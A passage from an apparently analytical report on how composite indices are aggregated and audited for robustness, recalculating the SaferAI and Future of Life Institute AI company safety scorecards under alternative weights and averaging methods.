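It also assumes that each domain is a separate route to disaster, but some safeguards back one another up. If a filter misses half of all dangerous requests and human monitoring misses 1% of what gets through, only 0.5% succeed, so the strong safeguard compensates for the weak one. SaferAI's better-of-two rule fits this situation, because outside verification can substitute for a company's own account. Other domains are neither routes to disaster nor backups. For example, a company that refuses to publish its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, makes its safety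 harder to check but doesn't open a new route to disaster.

Minimum rules also throw information away. In FLI's index, every company's grade for existential safety is its lowest, alone or in a tie. Under a minimum rule, the overall grades would therefore be two D+s, a D and six Fs, and the other five domains would have no effect. A company could improve its whistleblowing policy, security and testing without raising its overall grade.

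A single mistake also counts for more when the overall score is the minimum. Suppose a company deserves the same grade in six domains, and reviewers' grades are typically off by 0.3 points in either direction, one step on the letter scale. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel in the average, which is typically off by about 0.12 points. The minimum takes the grade with the most unfavourable error, so on average it is 0.38 points too low. The gap would be larger with more domains, because there would be more chances for a harsh grade.

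The choice matters more when data are missing. The company in the earlier example would score 80, 60 and 20 on three indicators if it published everything. Suppose it withholds the data for the third.

| Way of adding up | Everything published | 20 withheld, gap left out | 20 withheld, zero scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 53.3 | 70.0 | 46.7 |
| Geometric mean | 45.8 | 69.3 | 0 |
| Minimum | 20 | 60 | 0 |

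If the rater leaves gaps out, withholding the bad result raises the company's total by 16.7 points under the arithmetic mean and by 40 under the minimum rule. The rule meant to expose a company's weakest point therefore rewards hiding it the most. Scoring gaps as zero removes the reward, but under the minimum rule one unpublished document can then reduce a good company's total to zero. A rater who wants to judge safety by its weakest link must first be confident about every missing value, and those values are the least certain part of company ratings.

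## How auditors test whether a ranking is robust

Index builders make choices that another competent person would have made differently. Auditors try the alternatives to see how much the ranking depends on those choices. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed using uncertainty analysis to measure how far countries move in the ranking when the method changes, together with sensitivity analysis to show which choices cause those moves.

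### Recalculating a ranking many times

An uncertainty analysis has five steps.

1. The auditor lists the disputable choices, such as the treatment of gaps, the weights and the type of average, with the alternatives that a competent rater might defend.
2. A computer picks one alternative for each choice at random.
3. It recalculates every score and rank with that combination.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation.
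5. The auditor reports each country's median rank and its rank interval, often the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks.

When there are only a few choices to test, an auditor can try every combination. Suppose an index has three indicators, and each of five countries has the same score on all three. The five scores are 72, 62, 52, 42 and 32. These countries' totals stay the same whatever the weights or the type of average. A sixth country, X, scores 80 and 50 on the first two indicators and has no value for the third. The table shows X's total and rank when the auditor varies three choices.

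| Gap | Average | Equal weights | Half the weight on the first indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Arithmetic | 65.0 (2nd) | 70.0 (2nd) |
| Left out | Geometric | 63.2 (2nd) | 68.4 (2nd) |
| Zero | Arithmetic | 43.3 (4th) | 52.5 (3rd) |
| Zero | Geometric | 0 (6th) | 0 (6th) |

X's median rank is 2.5, and its ranks run from 2nd to 6th. If the index leaves out missing data, X's published rank is 2nd, the best in that range. A reader should therefore look at where the published rank falls in the interval as well as how wide the interval is.

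A 90% interval is the range of ranks where 90% of the simulated methods place a country. Nobody knows which of those methods is right, so the interval does not mean there is a 90% chance that the country's true rank is in that range.

### Tracing the movement to a choice

Sensitivity analysis divides the variation in a result among the choices that caused it. The result, $y$, can be one country's rank or the average number of places that all countries move from the published ranking. For each choice $x_i$, the auditor can calculate two indices:

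$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[\,y \mid x_i\,]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)} \qquad\qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{\operatorname{E}\big(\operatorname{Var}[\,y \mid x_{\sim i}\,]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

The first-order index, $S_i$, is the share of the variation in rank that a choice explains on its own. It is the correlation ratio from the discussion of effective weights, applied to a choice of method instead of an indicator. In the example, X's average rank is 2 when the auditor leaves the gap out and 4.75 when the auditor counts it as zero. The variance of those two averages is 1.89, and the variance of all eight ranks is 2.73, so the treatment of the gap has a first-order index of 69%.

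The total-effect index, $S_{Ti}$, also includes the variation a choice causes in combination with others. The auditor fixes all the choices except $x_i$ (written $x_{\sim i}$), measures how much the rank varies as $x_i$ changes, and averages the result over every setting of $x_{\sim i}$.

| Choice | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the gap | 69% | 85% |
| Type of average | 14% | 30% |
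| Weights | 1% | 2% |

The first-order indices add up to 84%. The other 16% comes from interactions, mainly because the type of average affects X's rank only when the gap counts as zero. When a choice has a total-effect index close to zero, as the weights do here, there is no need to argue about it.

Auditors often use a simpler test that changes one choice at a time and leaves the rest as published, but this can miss interactions between choices. For example, if the published version leaves the gap out and uses equal weights and an arithmetic mean, switching to a geometric mean keeps X in second place. The auditor would conclude that the type of average does not matter, although its total-effect index is 30%.

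### The Global Innovation Index

The established model for these audits comes from outside AI. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has audited the Global Innovation Index every year since 2011. The results here describe the 2025 edition, although WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has since published the *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026). Both editions cover 139 economies.

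Lagüera González and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations that varied three choices at once. They left missing values blank or estimated them with one of two statistical methods. They combined the seven pillars with an arithmetic mean or with formulas that let high scores offset low ones less, up to a geometric mean. They drew random pillar weights around the official ones, for example between 40% and 60% for each of the two pillars that measure innovation outputs.

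Every published rank fell within its 90% interval, and 73% of the economies ranked fewer than three places from their median. Ranking close to the median shows that the official method gives typical results, but not that the ranks are precise, because an economy can rank exactly at its median and still have a wide interval. Interval width is a better measure of precision, and 85 of the 139 economies had intervals less than ten places wide.

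Seven economies had intervals of more than 20 places: Brunei (33), Seychelles (29), Madagascar (26), Botswana (24), Malawi (23), Bahrain (21) and Ghana (21). The auditors advise readers to treat these ranks with caution. Seychelles and Malawi joined the index that year and only just met its minimum data requirement. Until 2016, more than 40 economies had intervals this wide, and the auditors credit the improvement to a stricter data requirement.

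The audit's conclusion gives different figures, with 81% of economies close to their median and five unreliable ranks, including those of Qatar and Iran. WIPO's *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2024 Global Innovation Index* (2024) shows that these figures are from the year before. The fall from 81% to 73% does not necessarily mean that the index got worse, because the 2025 audit tried more ways of averaging and covered six more economies.

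The auditors also gave each economy the pillar weights that maximized its score, as in the data envelopment analysis described earlier. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.995 with the official ones. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the auditors required each pillar to supply between 5% and 20% of an economy's score, which kept the weights fairly close to the official ones.

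### GIRAI's 47 rankings

Adeleke and colleagues' audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI used an adapted version of the Joint Research Centre's tool. It compared 47 alternative rankings instead of drawing thousands of random combinations.

| What varied | Alternatives | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Seven methods, including min-max scaling, standard scores and percentile ranks | |
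| Weights | GIRAI's own, equal, or random within a set range | |
| Average of the three pillars | Arithmetic or geometric | 7 × 3 × 2 = 42 |
| Rankings built only from ranks or pairwise comparisons | Median rank, average rank, two points systems and a contest between each pair of countries | 5 |

The order was most stable at the top and bottom, with Norway first and South Sudan last throughout their published intervals. Of the 135 countries, 32.6% had intervals at most five places wide, and 65.2% had intervals at most ten places wide. The other 47 had wider intervals, although the audit describes only "a few" countries as having relatively large ones. It does not name any country as unreliable, but nine countries in its table have intervals that span more than 20 places.

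| Country | Published rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102–131 |
| Israel | 41 | 28–52 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| Ethiopia | 73 | 69–91 |
| Mexico | 81 | 63–85 |
| Pakistan | 51 | 50–71 |

China's published rank is near the best end of its range, and South Africa's is near the worst end. The weights may explain this. GIRAI gives government policy 60% of the total and civil society 10%. Equal weights would more than triple civil society's share, which would lower the rank of a country with many AI policies but few independent organisations working on AI, and raise the rank of a country with the opposite profile.

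Changing the normalisation made the least difference as long as the pillars were combined with an arithmetic mean. Changing the weights mattered more, and equal weights moved countries further than random weights did. Geometric means and the pairwise contest moved them furthest, especially geometric means with equal weights. Many countries have zeros from GIRAI's survey, and zeros pull a geometric mean down sharply.

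Suppose a country scores 20 for policy, 0 for civil society and 70 for background conditions. GIRAI's formula gives it 33, while a plain geometric mean gives it 0 because one pillar score is 0. To soften this effect, the auditors added 50 to each pillar score before multiplying and subtracted 50 from the result. The country then gets 29.6, or 24.9 if the weights are also equal.

The published intervals leave out the choices that mattered most, because they cover only the 15 of 47 rankings that used a linear normalisation and an arithmetic mean. They also drop each country's best and worst result, which leaves 13. Adeleke and colleagues explain that these intervals are easier to interpret and consistent with GIRAI's own method. That is reasonable for a reader who accepts the method and wants to know how much its details matter, but anyone who doubts that good laws should make up for an absent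 civil society needs the wider intervals from all 47 rankings.

The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from missing data, since all 13 rankings use the same estimated values. Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda moved furthest when zeros replaced the estimates, yet their intervals, 97–108 and 103–114, are no wider than those of many countries with complete data.

Removing any single indicator had little effect on the ranking. Leaving out the share of low-carbon energy had the largest effect, moving countries by a total of 34 places, or about a quarter of a place per country. The ranking therefore depends much more on how GIRAI combines its pillars than on any one of its 38 indicators.

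The audit concludes that the index is reliable and that its sensitivity to weights and averages "should not be perceived as a weakness". It recommends better data on civil society so that GIRAI can give that pillar more weight in future editions. The conclusion about reliability holds for the top and bottom of the table. In the middle, a difference of five or ten places means little, and broad groups would describe the evidence better than individual ranks.

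### Random weights for Tortoise's index

The British news organisation Tortoise Media publishes a Global AI Index of countries' AI capacity, separate from WITSA's index of the same name. The 2023 edition scored 62 countries in seven areas. Research had a weight of 26%, commercial ventures 24%, the operating environment 6% and government strategy 4%. Tortoise based the weights partly on how complete the data were.

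Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, replaced Tortoise's weights with many sets of random ones and ranked one country above another if it came out ahead in more than half of the simulations. They then repeated the test with random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, so research always counted most and government strategy least.

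| Country | Tortoise's weights | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | Below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | Below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | Below 10 |

The top three places do not depend on the weights, but the United Kingdom ranks fourth only if research and commercial ventures count for more than the other areas. Tortoise gives those two areas half of the total weight, while random weights give them an average of two sevenths, or 29%. The places below fourth can change with much smaller adjustments. Canada and South Korea swapped places when the researchers moved one percentage point of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure.

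To compare whole rankings, the researchers measured the share of country pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. This share is 0 for identical rankings and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. It was about 0.30 between Tortoise's ranking and the one from random weights, and fell only to 0.26 when the random weights kept Tortoise's order of importance. Random weights changed the order within Tortoise's own top ten less, reversing eight or nine of its 45 pairs.

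Campello and colleagues argue that their rankings are more robust than Tortoise's because they lie closer to the simulated rankings, with a typical distance of about 0.1 instead of 0.25. But they built their rankings from those simulations, so this result is almost guaranteed. A ranking in the middle of many random ones is less sensitive to the weights, but it isn't necessarily a better measure of AI capacity. Random weights also aren't neutral, because on average they treat all seven areas as equally important, which few experts would accept.

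Their method improves on rank intervals in one way, by counting how often one country ranks above another. Two countries can both have intervals of 40 to 60 even though one ranks above the other in every simulation, because their ranks rise and fall together. Overlapping intervals alone therefore do not show that the order of two countries is uncertain.

Stanford leaves this kind of test to users of its Global AI Vibrancy Tool. Four senior members of its team proposed weights for each indicator and pillar, and the tool uses the median of their proposals. According to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, users can change any of these weights with a slider from 0 to 10. They can check in seconds whether a country keeps its rank under a different set of weights, but would need hundreds of attempts to find the range of ranks it could hold.

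### Stable rankings can still be wrong

An interval covers only the choices the auditor varied, over ranges the auditor picked. The simulations for the Global Innovation Index did not vary the choice of indicators or the normalisation. GIRAI's audit did vary the normalisation, but all 47 rankings use the same survey results. If the researchers overlooked a country's AI law, the country gets a zero in all of them, and its interval may be narrow and still exclude its correct rank.

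Stability also depends on how closely the indicators agree. An AI safety index built from ten indicators that all reflect a company's size, such as its staff, revenue and number of publications, would produce nearly the same order under any weights and any method of averaging. It would easily pass an audit while measuring size instead of safety. The Human Development Index had a milder version of this problem, because its components were so closely correlated that its weights hardly mattered. Lagüera González and colleagues call statistical soundness a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for a sound index.

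Audits can encourage authors to remove indicators that add information. In 2025 the Global Innovation Index added an indicator of how young a country's population is, which favours African economies. Its correlation with the overall index was −0.76. The auditors acknowledged that the indicator was conceptually important, but recommended keeping it as context outside the core index because it made the ranking more sensitive to weights. Removing it would make the ranking more stable, partly by leaving out the indicator on which poorer countries do best, but simulations can't determine whether a young population belongs in a measure of innovation.

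Robustness matters at least as much for company scorecards, because they rank few companies. Moving two places among nine companies crosses as much of the table as moving 30 places among 135 countries. The Foundation Model Transparency Index team compared its two scorers' decisions, which tests how consistently they read the evidence but not how the total depends on the indicators and their weights. Outsiders can test that dependence themselves, because the team publishes its decision on every indicator. They can do the same for SaferAI's ratings, since SaferAI publishes its score for every criterion. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewing confidential, so outsiders can vary only how the six domains combine into the overall score.

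## Recalculating two company scorecards

The published tables for SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's index are detailed enough for outsiders to run such tests. The calculations below do this for both scorecards. Neither organisation has published these calculations.

### A one-point lead

Stelling and colleagues score twelve companies' safety frameworks on four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The table lists the four percentages in that order, then combines them in four ways. The first is SaferAI's own method, an ordinary average. The min-max average rescales the dimensions before averaging them. The last column is the sum of a company's ranks in the four dimensions, so lower is better. Tied companies each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

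| Company | Four dimension scores (%) | Average | Geometric mean | Min-max average | Sum of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26, 21, 41, 49 | 34.25 | 32.4 | 86.4 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 32, 28, 38, 35 | 33.25 | 33.0 | 89.6 | 7 |
| G42 | 17, 18, 24, 38 | 24.25 | 23.0 | 55.8 | 19 |
| Meta | 23, 27, 20, 15 | 21.25 | 20.8 | 55.1 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22, 21, 27, 11 | 20.25 | 19.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 |
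| Microsoft | 7, 13, 28, 24 | 18.00 | 15.7 | 34.8 | 27 |
| Amazon | 11, 16, 23, 22 | 18.00 | 17.3 | 37.4 | 28 |
| xAI | 22, 21, 5, 16 | 16.00 | 13.9 | 37.7 | 28.5 |
| NVIDIA | 14, 11, 14, 23 | 15.50 | 14.9 | 29.3 | 30 |
| Magic | 12, 14, 8, 10 | 11.00 | 10.8 | 18.7 | 37.5 |
| Naver | 7, 7, 8, 17 | 9.75 | 9.0 | 10.2 | 39.5 |
| Cohere | 7, 5, 12, 7 | 7.75 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 44 |

Anthropic leads under SaferAI's method, and OpenAI leads under the other three. Anthropic leads because of governance, where it is 14 points ahead. OpenAI is 6 points ahead in risk identification and 7 in risk analysis, and its four scores are more even, which raises its geometric mean relative to Anthropic's. Min-max scaling also favours OpenAI because it divides each dimension by its range, and governance has the widest range, from 7% to 49%. This has the same effect on the order as cutting governance's weight from 25%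 to 17.6%.

Adding up places favours OpenAI because it turns the 14-point governance lead into two places. The result also depends on how the calculation handles ties. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all scored 21% in risk analysis, behind OpenAI and Meta, so each counts as fourth, the average of third, fourth and fifth. If all three counted as third instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie with totals of 7.

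The order also depends on the weights. Suppose governance has weight $g$ and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is then

$$L = 14g + \frac{(3 - 6 - 7)(1-g)}{3} = 14g - \frac{10(1-g)}{3}$$

The lead disappears when $g = 10/52$, or 19.2%. If governance counts for less than that, OpenAI comes first. SaferAI rounds the dimension scores to whole percentages, so the exact threshold could be anywhere from about 14% to 24%. Rounding could also reverse the result for the geometric mean, where only 0.7 points separate the two companies.

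It is also possible to ask how often Anthropic would lead if every set of four weights were equally likely. Let $d_i$ be its lead in dimension $i$, which is −6, −7, 3 and 14 in the four dimensions. The share of all weightings that put it ahead is

$$P = \sum_{d_i > 0} \frac{d_i^{\,3}}{\prod_{j \neq i}(d_i - d_j)} = \frac{2744}{4620} - \frac{27}{990} = 0.57$$

That is not far from a coin toss.

Small changes in the scores matter as much as changes in the weights, and can reverse the closest results. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) gives earlier SaferAI governance scores of 48% for Anthropic and 38% for OpenAI, compared with 49% and 35% in the table above. With the older scores, both companies would average exactly 34. Google DeepMind's older governance score, 16% instead of 11%, would raise its average to 21.5 and put it ahead of Meta. These recalculated averages mix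 older and newer scores, so they don't describe the companies at any one time. Both the companies' frameworks and SaferAI's reading of them may have changed.

The ranking is also based on documents that companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. It includes a section on external review of the company's risk reports and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

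These changes could move Anthropic's score in either direction. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for replacing its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. SaferAI marks down this kind of language. Its criterion on halting development counts for 3.25% of the total, so a fall of 50 percentage points on it would lower Anthropic's total by 1.6 points, more than its lead. External audit counts for 2.5%, so a gain of 50 percentage points would add 1.25 points. SaferAI's online ratings, updated in July 2026, are the better guide to the companies' current frameworks.

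### Orders that weights cannot reverse

Some parts of SaferAI's ranking are much more secure. If one company scores at least as high as another in every dimension, it dominates the other, and no choice of weights can reverse their order. Anthropic dominates nine of the other eleven companies, all except OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI also dominates nine, all except Anthropic and G42.

First place therefore always goes to Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta beats Anthropic only in risk analysis and loses to OpenAI in all four dimensions, while G42 beats OpenAI only in governance and loses to Anthropic in all four. Whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI does not come first is also fairly safe in second place. If the remaining weight is split equally among the other three dimensions, G42 passes OpenAI only if governance counts for more than 81% of the total, and Meta passes Anthropic only if risk analysis counts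 for more than 76%.

Across the whole table, dominance settles 33 of the 66 pairs of companies, although four of those rely on a tie between two rounded scores. The order of the other 33 depends on the weights. Meta and Google DeepMind are one such pair. Google DeepMind is 7 points ahead in risk treatment, which covers the safeguards a company applies, and behind in the other three dimensions by 1, 6 and 4 points. If risk treatment has weight $t$, Google DeepMind's lead is

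$$L = 7t - \frac{11(1-t)}{3}$$

which is positive once $t$ exceeds 11/32, or about 34%. Someone who thinks that safeguards matter somewhat more than paperwork about risk could easily choose such a weight. But Meta keeps its lead under about 70% of all possible weightings, and under all four methods in the table.

The companies in third, fourth and fifth place, and the last three, also keep their places under all four methods, but the four in the middle do not. Microsoft and Amazon have exactly the same average, so their order is arbitrary. xAI ranges from sixth place with min-max scaling to ninth with a geometric mean, because it scored only 5% for risk treatment. Min-max scaling reduces the effect of that score because companies' risk treatment scores are widely spread, so each point counts for less.

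### The top three in the Future of Life Institute's index

For each company, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes a letter grade in each domain and an overall score to two decimal places. These are the results for summer 2026.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
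| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

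Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than all six other companies in every domain, so no set of domain weights can move another company into the top three. Neither can the geometric mean, the minimum rule or any other formula in which a better grade never lowers a company's score. Rounding to letter grades does not affect this result, because a higher letter always means a higher underlying average.

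The margin is sometimes a single letter step. Meta's C- for safety frameworks is just below Google DeepMind's C, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in current harms. Still, the same three companies were also ahead of the rest in every domain of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), except information sharing, where xAI's C matched Google DeepMind's.

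The order within the top three is less certain, but not by much. Judging by the letters alone, Anthropic dominates OpenAI, with four higher grades and two ties. FLI reports, however, that OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where both have a C+. A C+ covers averages from 2.3 up to 2.7, so OpenAI's lead there must be less than 0.4 points. Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 amounts to 2.28 points over the six domains. If OpenAI is 0.4 ahead in risk assessment, Anthropic must be ahead by 2.68 points over the other five, or 0.54 on average. For OpenAI to come first, risk assessment's weight $r$ would have to satisfy

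$$0.4\,r > 0.54\,(1 - r)$$

which requires $r$ to be above 57%. Any smaller lead in risk assessment would require an even higher weight.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) gives Anthropic a similarly secure lead over OpenAI, 46 points to 35. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses everything OpenAI does and more, except for OpenAI's programme that rewards people for finding flaws in its AI systems and its policy on keeping and deleting users' data. The scores imply that the companies share 33 points and that Anthropic earns 13 that OpenAI does not. To put OpenAI ahead, the two exceptions would have to count for more than those 13 indicators combined, or more than 6.5 times as much each on average.

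Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on all three scorecards, but a modest change in one weight is enough to reverse the order on SaferAI's. A reader who compares only ranks would miss this difference between the scorecards.

### The fragile lower half

Below the top three, the letter grades can give a different order from the published scores. Alibaba Cloud has the same grade as Z.ai in five domains and a higher one in governance, so its letters average 0.68 and Z.ai's average 0.57. Yet Z.ai's published score is higher, at 0.88 to Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. Z.ai must have lost more when FLI rounded the domain averages down.

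If the letter grades were exact, dominance would determine the order of 31 of the 36 pairs of companies in the index. But the published scores reverse the order of one of those pairs, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and in another 12 the companies tie in at least one domain, which could hide a difference in either direction. Only the remaining 18 are certain, and each pairs a top-three company with one of the other six. All six lower companies have an F for existential safety, so the letters are not enough to show that any of them dominates another.

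If we remove current harms, the domain whose grades agree least with the others, the remaining letter grades put xAI fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The published scores don't support that ranking.

The true averages for the other five domains are unknown, but we can calculate their ranges. Z.ai's score of 0.88 means its six domain averages add up to about 5.28. Its C- for current harms represents a score between 1.7 and 2.0. Subtracting that leaves 3.28 to 3.58 for the other five domains, an average of about 0.66 to 0.72. The table also allows for rounding in the overall score, which widens the ranges slightly.

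| Company | Published score | Current harms | Average of the other five letters | Range for the true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.65 | F (0 to 0.7) | 0.54 | 0.63–0.79 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- (1.7 to 2.0) | 0.48 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- (1.7 to 2.0) | 0.34 | 0.65–0.72 |

All three ranges overlap, so any of the companies could be in fifth place. Every letter average is below the possible range, and Z.ai's is only about half of its true value. xAI would be ahead of both rivals if its average for current harms was about 0.3 or lower. That is plausible given the reports about its Grok chatbot, but an F can stand for anything below 0.7. FLI could settle the question without revealing any reviewer's individual grade by publishing its domain averages to two decimal places, as it does for the overall scores.

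Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are so close that small changes can reverse their order. If Alibaba Cloud's hidden governance average were half a point higher than Z.ai's, raising the weight of governance from 16.7% to 18.3% would put Alibaba Cloud ahead.

Meta's fourth place is more secure. Without current harms, its average is between 1.38 and 1.45, about twice that of the companies below it. Z.ai has a C- on current harms and Meta a D-, so Z.ai would catch up if current harms had a high enough weight, somewhere between 38% and 49% depending on the averages behind the letter grades.

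### Why raters disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

Only five companies appear in all three of the main company ratings, because SaferAI leaves out companies without a framework.

| Company | SaferAI | FLI, summer 2026 | FMTI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | 41 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | 31 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | 14 |

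SaferAI, FLI and the transparency index all rank Anthropic first and xAI last. They disagree about two pairs. SaferAI ranks Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, and the transparency index ranks Google ahead of OpenAI. Their scores correlate at 0.87 for SaferAI and FLI, 0.68 for SaferAI and the transparency index, and 0.93 for FLI and the transparency index. With only five companies, one very low scorer like xAI can produce most of a correlation, so these figures are weak evidence of how closely the raters would agree on a larger group.

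This problem is older in finance, where investors use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record and agencies often rate the same company very differently. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six agencies and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between their ratings. The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in how agencies assessed the same thing (measurement) accounted for 56% of it. Another 38% came from differences in what they rated (scope), such as whether they included lobbying, and only 6% from how much they counted each thing (weights).

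The same division helps explain why SaferAI and FLI disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Five companies are too few to repeat the statistical analysis, but the published grades allow a rough test of each explanation.

Scope explains most of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in FLI's index. The lead is 0.69 points overall, or 4.14 points summed over six domains. Only the safety frameworks domain covers the same ground as SaferAI's ratings, and the two companies' grades there, a C and a C-, differ by less than 0.6 points. At least 85% of the lead therefore comes from subjects such as testing, benchmark results and information sharing, which SaferAI's ratings either leave out or cover only where a framework mentions them. Scope probably also explains much of the difference between SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch, which puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. Stelling and colleagues note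 that other assessments include safety research and the documentation published with new models.

Scope does not fully explain the disagreement, because the two raters also disagree about the frameworks themselves. In FLI's winter 2025 edition, the closest in time to SaferAI's ratings, reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+, three grade steps lower. SaferAI rated Meta's framework higher than Google DeepMind's.

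Different weights could explain a small reversal, but not one this large. In SaferAI's table, Google DeepMind passes Meta once risk treatment counts for more than a third of the score. But FLI's reviewers put Meta well behind and gave Google DeepMind the same grade as Anthropic, a C+. The next table uses SaferAI's scores to compare the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta.

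| Dimension | Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind's lead over Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 4 | −1 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 0 | −6 |
| Risk treatment | 14 | 7 |
| Risk governance | 38 | −4 |

In every row, the first number is at least twice the second, so under any weights Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is at least twice Google DeepMind's lead over Meta. In FLI's grades, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were less than 0.4 points apart, while Google DeepMind was more than 0.6 ahead of Meta. If the reviewers' grades rise roughly in proportion to the quality that SaferAI measures, no weights could turn SaferAI's scores into FLI's grades, so the reviewers must have judged the same documents differently. Berg and colleagues call this kind of difference measurement.

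The two raters' comments support this. They noticed many of the same strengths but disagreed about how heavily to penalise vague wording. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for modelling how its systems could lead to disaster, the highest score of any company, and FLI's reviewers also praised Meta's "strong threat modeling", though they called its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. FLI's reviewers credited Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", although its framework was the only one to cover all four of SaferAI's suggested areas of risk.

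Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to score it higher in individual categories. This could affect FLI's panel because several reviewers grade more than one domain. A reviewer who has just read about Google DeepMind's research and testing may read its framework more generously. SaferAI's researchers score 65 separate criteria and publish a quotation for each, so a general impression is less able to influence the result, though it could still affect borderline cases. Neither organisation has tested for a rater effect.

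Scorecards can also disagree because they were made at different times. This was less of a problem for the ESG study, which compared ratings from the same year. Meta published a second, fuller framework in April 2026, and Google DeepMind revised its own that month. In FLI's summer edition, Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose to a C-, while Google DeepMind's fell to a C after reviewers objected that it had in effect dropped its earlier commitments to pause. The gap shrank from three steps on the letter-grade scale to one. SaferAI and FLI might agree about the newest documents, or one of them might still put Meta ahead.

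### Raters who use each other's work

When AI scorecards agree, they confirm each other less than they seem to, because some of them share evidence. FLI's safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's four dimensions and the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, which SaferAI provided. FLI's reviewers did all the grading themselves. For its indicator on technical safety research, FLI started from AI Lab Watch's list of companies' publications, then added newer papers and companies that the site did not cover.

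If reviewers weighted the existential safety indicators equally, technical safety research and the safety frameworks domain would together make up about a fifth of FLI's index. An error in the shared evidence could affect more than one rating. For example, if SaferAI's researchers overlooked a passage in a company's framework, FLI's reviewers might never see it.

This overlap did not produce FLI's ranking of the five companies on all three lists. The following ranges exclude the whole safety frameworks domain and are calculated in the same way as those for current harms.

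| Company | Range for the average without safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.59–2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.19–2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95–2.02 |
| Meta | 1.18–1.25 |
| xAI | 0.51–0.59 |

None of the ranges overlap, so the order is the same with or without SaferAI's contribution. FLI's agreement with SaferAI that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the other three therefore does not come only from that contribution. But the agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would provide, because both raters also depend on what the companies choose to publish. Averaging the two scorecards into a single ranking would also count SaferAI's choice of criteria twice.

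G42's third place in SaferAI's table raises a different question of independence, since SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42 ranks third because of its governance score of 38%, which is second only to Anthropic's. If governance counted for less than about 14% of the total, Meta would pass G42. With the median governance score of 20%, G42 would average 19.75% and come fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

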